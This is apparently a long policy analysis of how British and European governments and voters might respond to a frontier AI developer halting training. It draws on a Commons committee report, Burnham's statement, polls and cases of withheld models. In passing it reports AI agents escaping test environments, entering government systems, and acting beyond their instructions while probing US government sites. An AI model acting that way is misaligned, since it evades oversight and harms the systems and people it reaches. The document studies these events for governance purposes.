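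It also makes this case on economic grounds. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy, but only if people and businesses trust the technology enough to use it. The committee believes that agents that escaped test environments and got into government systems have already damaged that trust. The £38 billion is an upper estimate, and a halt would also postpone some of the gains. But the argument gives ministers who care most about growth a reason to want a power they might otherwise see as hostile to business.

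A national power has limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could prevent a company from selling a model in Britain, but a ban would probably not stop the same company from training it in Texas. A power over deployment therefore works best against a finished model that is dangerous. The separate gap on internal use and training matters more for loss of control, because a model could cause harm inside the laboratory before anyone decided whether to release it.

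The committee recommends combining targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because it does not expect one law to solve all these problems. The government customarily replies to such reports within two months, so a reply is due in January 2027.

### Burnham's statement and the AISI letter

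On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees, that he wanted "a new conversation about AI". He read from a letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent him the day before. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development, and that AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

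The directors were blunter elsewhere in the letter, writing that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also said there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). Their evidence included OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

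Burnham went slightly further than his advisers. In Byrne's transcript, he finishes quoting the letter and then says in his own words that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", though The Straits Times attributes that view to the letter. The directors had called the prospect "highly uncertain". The difference matters for predicting his reaction to a halt, because a prime minister who already believes the danger is approaching will need less persuading.

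He proposed four guardrails for international agreement:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Verification:** independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

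Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies, to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami. He accepted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries and to companies that wanted independent tests.

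In the statement, Burnham did not ask any developer to slow down or stop, and none of the four guardrails requires it. The first comes closest, since people who can "step in" must presumably be able to switch a system off. The last gives some support to holding back a release. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. He gave less support to a training halt, although he had accepted the main reason a developer might give for one.

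His approach also relied heavily on the companies. On 28 November he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis about their research and what governments should do, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. Byrne noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its use of AI for safety. He asked whether the laboratories would go along with the four principles, and Burnham answered that some people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed. Anthropic disclosed its training delay on the day of the hearing, but Burnham's office did not say whether Amodei had told him about it beforehand.

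Much of the statement also dealt with immediate security problems. A cyber-attack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said its speed suggested that the attackers had used AI. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham's firmest new instructions were to investigate the attack and review every department's cyber defences.

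### What is law and what is only said

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Demand on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and data protection | Law | Obey general rules, which do not deal with dangerous capabilities |
| AISI's testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Give access by consent |
| The Cyber Bill's AI clause | Before Parliament; regulations to follow | Accept inspection and testing if essential services depend on its models |
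| Reporting of near misses | Under consideration | None yet |
| A power to halt deployment | Gap identified by a Commons committee; not government policy | None yet |
| "Do not release the system" | Ministerial appeal | Withhold a model whose risks it cannot control |
| The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Aims for negotiation in 2027 | Possibly disclosure, outside checks and human control |

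British law neither requires a developer to halt nor specifically forbids it. If a company stopped work on safety grounds, ministers could use the authority of their office and draw on a good technical institute, but they would have no special legal process for examining the decision or extending it to other developers.

### A return to safety, or a wider idea of security

The government's language in November resembles the language of 2023. Burnham said his compact would be about "AI safety", and credited Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted Bletchley, with founding AISI. He also treated human control as a principle that should hold whether or not an attacker is involved. Narayan was AI minister both when he answered a safety debate by talking about growth zones and when he told companies not to release systems they could not control, so a new minister cannot explain the change in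 tone. The new prime minister and the escapes of AI agents over the summer could both explain it.

The government's actions fit better with a broader security policy. It put its AI provisions in a cyber security bill and tied them to essential services. Most of the extra security money in the October Budget went to cyber defence and biosecurity rather than AISI. Narayan called frontier AI "a question of national security", though also one of "democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Ministers may have recognised that an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers harms the hospital even if no criminal sent it.

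*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), quotes the government's definition of AI safety, which covers the prevention of harm "whether accidental or deliberate". That definition already included protection from hackers, so Britain could now be doing the same work whether it is called safety or security. But a safety policy would cover a laboratory that cannot control its model, even if no essential service uses the model and no enemy is trying to steal it. The Cyber Bill's clause apparently does not cover that case.

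On the evidence so far, the second interpretation fits the law better, and the first fits what Burnham has said. His statement was only a few days old by early December, too recent for legislation to have followed, so the difference between his statement and the law is not yet a sign of insincerity. But Labour has been promising binding rules since 2024, which is a good reason to give the proposed law more weight than the speech.

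Several decisions in the coming months should make the government's direction clearer. The Cyber Bill's regulations could count a model's escape inside a laboratory as a reportable incident, or limit reportable incidents to attacks on essential services. In January ministers could accept the committee's case for controls on training and a power to halt deployment, or refer it to another consultation. A separate frontier AI bill that gave AISI a right of access would be strong evidence of a return to safety, particularly if it covered unreleased models. The Manchester Compact could state when a developer must stop, as the Seoul commitments did, or include only commitments to openness and good intentions. The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, is a weaker test, because any government worried about hackers would publish one.

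## Surveys on slowing and regulating AI

A government responding to a halt would consider voters as well as advisers and investors. Clear majorities in Britain and France want governments to regulate AI even if that slows its development. Support for slowing or stopping development is harder to measure because pollsters ask about it less often, campaign groups commissioned some of the best-known polls, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

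### Whether AI is moving too fast

In *UK AI Compass*, a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, 65 per cent said it is. YouGov collected the data. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the result well, because 60 per cent had used an AI tool.

Elena Simperl of King's College London interprets public opinion differently. The pollster Opinium carried out the college's survey, which was mainly about work, in April 2026. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact. Simperl concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to "do it better", as Greenberg reports in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*. The 65 per cent figure is more direct evidence of what people think about AI's pace. But the two views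 are compatible, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want companies to improve it instead of stopping.

No recent poll appears to cover EU-wide opinion on how fast AI should be developed. The nearest evidence is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which found that people in 25 countries, including Britain and France, were generally more concerned than excited about AI in early 2025.

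### Whether governments should regulate more strictly

The best evidence comes from a question in YouGov's own monthly survey in late 2025. Respondents chose between effective government rules, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and more freedom for companies to develop it under lighter rules. In Britain, 78 per cent chose regulation and 8 per cent chose free development, the widest gap among the countries that English, Posthofen and colleagues discuss in *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*. YouGov appears to have repeated the question with 4,668 British adults in February 2026, and the split was 79 to 8, according to *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

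Support for regulation is lower in the EU, but majorities chose it in all seven member states covered by YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*. The share ranged from 55 per cent in Romania to 73 per cent in Spain, while between 11 and 20 per cent chose free development. Among the 1,001 adults YouGov (2025) questioned in Germany, 59 per cent chose regulation and 22 per cent were undecided. Only Romania had a lower share for regulation than Germany, so France's was between 59 and 73 per cent.

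Britons are also unhappy with the voluntary system their government uses. In the survey's longer report, *UK Compass*, 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and only 10 per cent had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. 78 per cent wanted AISI or a similar body to have real powers. These answers support giving AISI the legal right of access it still lacks. They are less informative about a halt, which would also be voluntary.

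### Whether to slow or stop development

The most useful poll question for judging how the public would receive a halt would be whether people want AI development to slow or stop even if other countries carry on. No British, French or EU-wide poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to include the condition about other countries, but several come close to measuring support for slowing or stopping development.

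A YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, reported in Perrigo's *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (2025), found that 60 per cent backed a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI. In the same poll, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), also worked with YouGov in 2025. According to its *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73 per cent of Britons favoured "halting the quick development" of superintelligence, and 71 per cent supported a licensing regime.

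The best French evidence also comes from an interested party. OpinionWay ran a survey in spring 2026 for CeSIA, a French AI safety group whose summary gives no sample size. In CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, 42 per cent of respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it temporarily, and 8 per cent wanted to accelerate it in France and Europe. CeSIA fairly presents this as a rejection of acceleration across the political spectrum. But half of the respondents were in neither group, so the poll does not show a French majority for a pause. Many more respondents, 75 per cent, feared a loss of control.

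### How wording changes the answer

The table ranks the main results by support for the more cautious answer.

| Question in substance | Place and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to prove safety before release | Britain, early 2025 | 87% in favour |
| Regulate even if this slows AI, or let companies develop it freely | Britain, late 2025 | 78% to 8% |
| Halt the quick development of superintelligence | Britain, 2025 | 73% in favour |
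| Is AI moving too fast? | UK, December 2025 | 65% yes |
| Put safety, rights and ethics first, or performance and innovation | France, spring 2026 | 62% to 21% |
| Ban "smarter-than-human" models | Britain, early 2025 | 60% in favour |
| Move responsibly at the expense of speed, or fast to stay at the frontier | UK, 2024 | 43% to 39% |
| Slow sharply or pause, or accelerate | France, spring 2026 | 42% to 8% |

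The cautious side leads by 70 points on YouGov's regulation question but by only 4 in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. In both questions, more caution means less speed, but ITIF's also includes a reason to want speed: staying at the frontier. The questions differ in other ways, and ITIF published its result more than a year earlier, before some of the events that have since made people more worried, so wording explains only part of the gap, though probably a large part.

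The two British questions about stopping advanced AI are a closer match, since YouGov asked both in 2025. Support was 13 points higher for halting "quick" development, as ControlAI's question put it, than for a ban. Some people who agreed with that wording may have wanted development to slow rather than stop.

After a real halt, the debate would be framed more like ITIF's question than YouGov's. Opponents would say that Britain or France was giving up its place at the frontier, and they might mention China. Mentioning China could be effective, because people in many countries already think it leads in AI, according to a June 2026 Public First poll reported by The Next Web.

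Foreign pressure does not always weaken support for strict rules, however. When YouGov asked about regulating big technology companies at the risk of annoying President Trump, 75 per cent of Britons wanted enforcement and 9 per cent preferred a lighter touch. In France the split was 53 to 17. English and colleagues think Trump's unpopularity explains much of these results, so an argument about losing to China might weaken support for strict rules much more than one about offending Washington.

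### How much voters care

AI is not among the issues that worry people most. In June 2026 the issues adults in Great Britain named most often were the cost of living (88 per cent), the National Health Service (78 per cent) and the economy (70 per cent), according to the Office for National Statistics.

People also express much more concern when they do not have to choose among their fears. In December 2025, 75 per cent of 1,287 UK adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Earlier that year, YouGov had asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. On average, only 13 per cent picked robots or AI, one point fewer than picked bees dying out. Nuclear war came first with 61 per cent. The average includes countries other than Britain, but that can hardly explain a gap of 62 points between the two polls.

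A survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries suggests that opinion is also less settled in France. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 46 per cent of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. In France, 44 per cent were neutral or did not know whether AI was good or bad. YouGov found the French the most sceptical of the seven EU publics it surveyed, with 44 per cent expecting harm to society and 31 per cent expecting benefit. The two findings are compatible because the rest of the continent is fairly relaxed about AI. Many French voters could still change their minds, and a halt by Mistral might be the first AI news to persuade them to.

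Social Europe calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue" on which a party can lose a coalition but not build one. Low salience would mostly leave ministers free to praise a developer that halted, or quietly press it to resume, without many voters changing sides. They would have less freedom if the halt threatened jobs or investment, because it would then become part of the argument about the economy, which voters care about far more.

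There are two reasons not to dismiss public opinion on AI. People who favour regulation are more likely to vote than those who do not, according to *UK Compass*, and most of these polls were taken before AI agents escaped in the summer of 2026. In September, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

### The parliamentary campaign for binding rules

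The clearest organised support for strict AI rules in Westminster comes from a campaign by ControlAI, which began systematically briefing parliamentarians in November 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures and 93 sat at Westminster. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons.

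The supporters come from several parties. Those named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include the Conservatives Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and John Whittingdale. The Labour signatories include Anneliese Dodds and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Ben Lake of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru also signed, as did Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party group. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones appears on ControlAI's page about its British work.

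The signatories asked the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They did not ask any company to halt. ControlAI also drafted a full bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. When the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, it also urged Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against strict regulation, as City AM reported in *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

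The campaign relies on the language of security. It warns in its statement that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and a peer retiring from the Lords compared the threat to nuclear war in a commentary for RUSI. This language makes it easier for defence-minded politicians to take loss of control seriously, but it does not commit them to accepting economic sacrifice. In a July interview with Fortune (2026) about the campaign, Berger hoped for formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a threat and for "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities.

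Politicians risk little by signing a statement. The Commons business committee's November report is better evidence of what MPs might support, because the committee examined specific powers, including one to stop deployment. Still, ControlAI gathered its signatures mostly by approaching politicians it did not know, so some were evidently sympathetic. A developer that halted could expect a few dozen MPs to defend its reasons, and many of them would probably also say that companies should not make such decisions alone.

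The French Parliament and the European Parliament do not appear to have an equivalent campaign. CeSIA cites a Politico report that some European lawmakers consider current EU laws inadequate against AI's hacking abilities, but that is a narrower worry. ControlAI's German campaign for an international ban on superintelligent AI has one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The AI Act probably explains part of the difference. British parliamentarians are asking for binding rules that the EU already has, and members of the European Parliament can try to strengthen those rules by amending them.

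### A halt by a named company

No published poll appears to measure how people would react if Google DeepMind or Mistral stopped work. Poll questions about regulation concern what governments should do, and those about superintelligence concern a technology that no particular employer or town would lose if it were banned. Someone who supports a general ban might feel differently if a British laboratory stopped while its Californian rivals continued.

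*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. In the poll reported by Perrigo, only 9 per cent trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. People who dislike these companies may be glad to see one halt development, but they may also doubt its reasons. Public support for a stronger AISI suggests that confirmation of the danger by AISI would persuade more people than the company's own account.

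Worries about jobs could also lead some people to support a halt. Six in ten people in the King's College London survey expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. If a developer paused because it could not control its model, they might welcome the pause but be disappointed when the developer solved the problem and resumed.

National loyalty would probably matter more for Mistral. In the Public First poll, people trusted models from their own country most. In a French government consultation in early 2026, 54 per cent of participants wanted the state to regulate the technology, and the same share wanted it to support French and European companies. CIANum, France's council on AI and digital technology, published the answers, which did not come from a representative sample. A halt by Mistral would force people who want both regulation and support for these companies to choose between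 them. A pollster could test that choice by describing the halt to all respondents, telling only half of them that American and Chinese developers would continue, and comparing the answers.

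## European reactions when developers held models back

European officials have already had to respond when American developers kept models from them. The best-documented case is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted training later that year, but European officials said much less about that.

### Models that reached Europe late or never

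The figures that Smith cited against the Cyber Bill's AI clause, 7 per cent of releases delayed or withheld in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The study covered 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It counted the models that came to the EU or Britain later than to the United States, or not at all, and searched public sources for the most likely reason.

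The researchers identified 68 delays and non-releases. The two percentages equal roughly 41 cases in the EU and 26 in Britain, so the total apparently counts a model twice if its developer held it back from both. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 to regulation. Another nine had causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text models. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, a result Figueiredo (2026) put in the headline *GDPR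 — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

This weakens Smith's argument, because the Cyber Bill's clause does not deal with personal data. She could still reply that unclear rules cause delays whatever their subject.

The delays also rarely kept Europeans from the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European software developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the day of the American launch. Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market.

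The study did not go through formal peer review, and its account of causes depends partly on what companies chose to say. A company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that its product was not ready. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period, when the Commission could not yet enforce them.

GovAI measures European delays against release in the United States, and this baseline matters more than the points above for predicting the response to a halt. If a developer withholds a model from nearly everyone, Americans included, there is no European delay to count. GovAI mentions such restricted releases, including Mythos, separately. The 7 and 11 per cent therefore mostly measure how cautious companies were about European law, rather than about their own models.

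### Meta's multimodal Llama models

Meta blamed regulation when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024. The models were multimodal, meaning they could process images as well as text. According to ActuIA, Meta chose to suspend the European launch rather than deal with three EU laws at once: the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms. In the licences for later multimodal Llama models, Meta refused rights to people and companies based in the EU. The EU's rules on general-purpose models still took effect on schedule in August 2025.

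Cases like this gave critics of regulation concrete examples. A commentary in Fortune (2025) listed products from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple that had come late to Europe, and blamed the legal environment for every delay. Its newest example was Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was still unavailable in Britain and the EU that January. OpenAI released it in both at the end of February.

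None of these cases fits the definition of a halt, because the companies cited legal risk instead of danger. When a company blames a law, it has a reason to make the delay as visible as possible, and its supporters can ask the government to change the law. The cases suggest that a halt would be different, because ministers could not resolve it by changing a law if the developer had stopped because its model was dangerous.

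### Britain's response to the Mythos restriction

Anthropic introduced Mythos on 7 April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The first users included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and Google, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic later added 150 companies in 15 countries, provided that they met its security requirements.

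AISI was among the few European bodies with early access to Mythos. It had tested the model by 15 April, when Kendall and Jarvis (2026), then technology secretary and security minister, wrote *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. They reported AISI's finding that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any other it had assessed. They added that the capabilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

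Other British authorities took the same position. In a letter to the Financial Times, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, urged organisations to raise their security standards (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The Record reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned of possible systemic cyber risks. It also quoted sceptics, including the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who thought that early claims might exaggerate the immediate threat.

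Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the "urgent challenge" from increasingly capable AI. It was slightly more measured than the ministers, describing Mythos as only "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, though part of a rapidly accelerating trend.

Kendall and Jarvis accepted Anthropic's reason for holding the model back, though they neither praised the decision nor complained about it. Eight days after the launch, they repeated the substance of Anthropic's warning in a letter to the whole of British business, which they could do because AISI had checked it. They also used the letter to promote AISI, which they said gave the government an "independently verified" view of what the models could do. The restriction affected the government very little, since its own specialists had access to the model.

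### The Commission's requests for access

The EU was in a much weaker position. When Politico contacted eight national cyber agencies, only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model, according to Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026).

The Commission's first public response, on 17 April, was about law. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was discussing the models with Anthropic, and pointed out that the company had signed the Code of Practice. He said that signatories had to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). On this view, keeping a model off the European market does not end a developer's duties to the EU.

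The Commission then spent weeks asking for access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the Commission access to a new model of its own. According to IAPP, Regnier warned that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

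At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask in person for access to Mythos, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. Anthropic then offered access to ENISA. The Commission welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access", but the two sides still had to agree how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe.

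Officials mostly asked for access, but some people outside the institutions were already treating the episode as a question of European independence. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official who teaches at KU Leuven, told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution created a "bottleneck for access to this power" and could affect Europe's technological sovereignty.

Neither the British ministers nor the Commission called on Anthropic to release Mythos to the public. The Commission wanted the model for official use, and could have wanted this and still thought Anthropic was right to keep it from everyone else. It complained that an American company had decided who could prepare for the danger, and that Europe was among the last to get access.

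### The cut-off of June 2026

The talks with ENISA were still under way when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew Mythos as well as Fable 5, which had been on general sale. The controls followed the discovery of a jailbreak that Anthropic called too narrow to justify such a broad response, according to The Next Web (2026).

The developer did not choose this, so it was not a halt, but it still shows how European governments behaved when they lost models that people were already using, again for stated security reasons. Keir Starmer's government asked Washington for an exemption. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that White House officials said there was "zero chance" of one. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, thought the refusal exposed how much Britain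 depended on American AI.

Accounts conflict on whether the EU lost access to Mythos. The Next Web lists ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off. But on 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission was better placed to know than The Next Web, so ENISA had probably never used the model. The Commission promised to "intensify" its talks with Anthropic.

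Britain's early access to models was not guaranteed either. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to AISI.

### Quieter reactions to the training halts

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause, after the Hugging Face attack, covered only some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The second came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). President Trump said that week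 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The Commission responded more to the incidents than to the pauses. It confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and said it was assessing the laboratories' recent safety improvements, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In October, Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny. By early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

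Stopping work therefore did not protect either company from questions about what had gone wrong earlier. That is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise escape scrutiny by announcing a pause after every accident. But these cases therefore show little about how the Commission would treat a developer that stopped before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay in November is closer to that. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company acted "proactively". It had also paused the general release of new models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, and had limited its own employees' use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the six-week delay applied to the release of the latest model, but in Amodei's passage it applies to the pretraining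 of the next one.

The same confusion reached the House of Commons on 30 November, when the Conservative MP David Reed asked the foreign secretary whether he had discussed with the United States Anthropic's decision to "pause the release" of its next model, and proposals to let the American government halt AI development temporarily. Chris Elmore replied for the Foreign Office on 3 December, as recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). He said that the government was "closely monitoring developments in frontier AI models", that AISI had strong relationships with developers including Anthropic, and that the prime minister would put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. He did not mention the pause or say whether the two governments had discussed it.

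Elmore's answer gave Anthropic no public credit, although Elmore had been asked about talks with Washington, not for an opinion of the company. The British government had called for human control of AI three days earlier and could easily have offered some. Such credit matters to Amodei's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he hopes that responsible behaviour will spread because recruits, customers and the media reward it, and he asks democratic governments to help set the pace of development.

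### The cases compared

| Who held back | Reason given | Who lost access | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: multimodal Llama models, from 2024 | EU regulation | Users based in the EU | The EU's rules on general-purpose models still began on schedule |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking ability | The public and most European authorities, but not AISI | Britain warned businesses; the Commission asked for access |
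| US government: Mythos and Fable 5, June 2026 (not a halt) | Security, after a jailbreak | Users in Britain and the EU, among others | Britain asked for an exemption; the Commission intensified its talks |
| OpenAI: training, from July and again in September 2026 | Agents acting beyond their instructions | Nobody | The Commission pursued the incidents |
| Anthropic: pretraining, November 2026 | Security of the weights, and alignment | Nobody | Britain was "closely monitoring" developments |

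### How far the cases apply to a local halt

European officials reacted most strongly when others had a model that they lacked. A local developer's decision to hold back a model could cause the same resentment if the developer shared it with Americans first, as Google did when it offered the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. If the developer instead gave the model to its own government's specialists, ministers would probably respond as Britain's did to Mythos, by accepting the reason for the hold and preparing for the threat.

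A training halt creates no such queue, because nobody has the model. It also takes nothing away from people who use the developer's existing products. This probably explains much of the silence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, and would apply equally to a pause in London or Paris. But British and French ministers had no responsibility for jobs, tax revenue or investment at the American companies, so they could stay silent. If a local developer stopped, journalists would ask them about it the same day.

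European governments would also have more influence over a local developer. The Commission had to send officials to California to ask for Mythos, and Starmer had to ask the White House for an exemption. A host government can summon a local company's managers, offer them money or computing power, and threaten to buy from someone else. It could use any of these to support a halt or to end it, and the American cases do not show which it would choose.

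The lack of praise for Anthropic is only weak evidence of indifference. Ministers rarely comment on a company's release schedule, and in April they had an urgent warning to deliver. The reason for the restriction also suited them, because Mythos was dangerous in the hands of hackers, AISI could measure the danger, and companies could respond by updating their software. None of this would apply if a developer stopped because it no longer trusted its own training methods.

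The greatest harm from a training halt would come later, to future access and national standing. GovAI found that Britain got every leading model without delay, wherever the developer was based, which is reassuring about access in normal times, but the June cut-off is less so. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, concludes that Britain cannot secure continued access to American frontier models on its own. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public computing programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

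Like Smith, the paper leaves out Google DeepMind when it describes Britain as hosting no frontier laboratory. A minister who agreed with that description would think Britain had little independence to lose from a halt at DeepMind. A minister who regarded DeepMind as British would think the halt made the country more dependent on the suppliers that had cut it off in June.

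## How Britain might receive a halt by Google DeepMind

Ministers could more easily treat a halt at Google DeepMind as a British matter if someone in Britain had ordered it. DeepMind's chair and its original laboratory are in London, but the executives who could order or overrule a halt work in California.

### Who could order or overrule a halt

The order for a halt would have to come from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule him. Demis Hassabis could only recommend a halt, because his new role is to advise the laboratory's leaders, as he and Pichai wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The Prime Minister's Office correctly called him DeepMind's chair on 30 November, although some news reports still give his old title of chief executive. The reorganisation may have changed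 less in practice than on paper, since Kavukcuoglu had in effect already been running DeepMind from day to day, according to Peers in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*.

Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, among the board candidates, but not Hassabis. Page and Brin together control just over half of the shareholders' votes, so they could replace a board that backed a halt they opposed. Brin also takes a close interest in the work. A DeepMind engineer interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) called him "incredibly hands-on".

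DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the 2026 reorganisation moved still more power to California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Even if Google is right, that autonomy may not include the freedom to give up the company's next flagship product.

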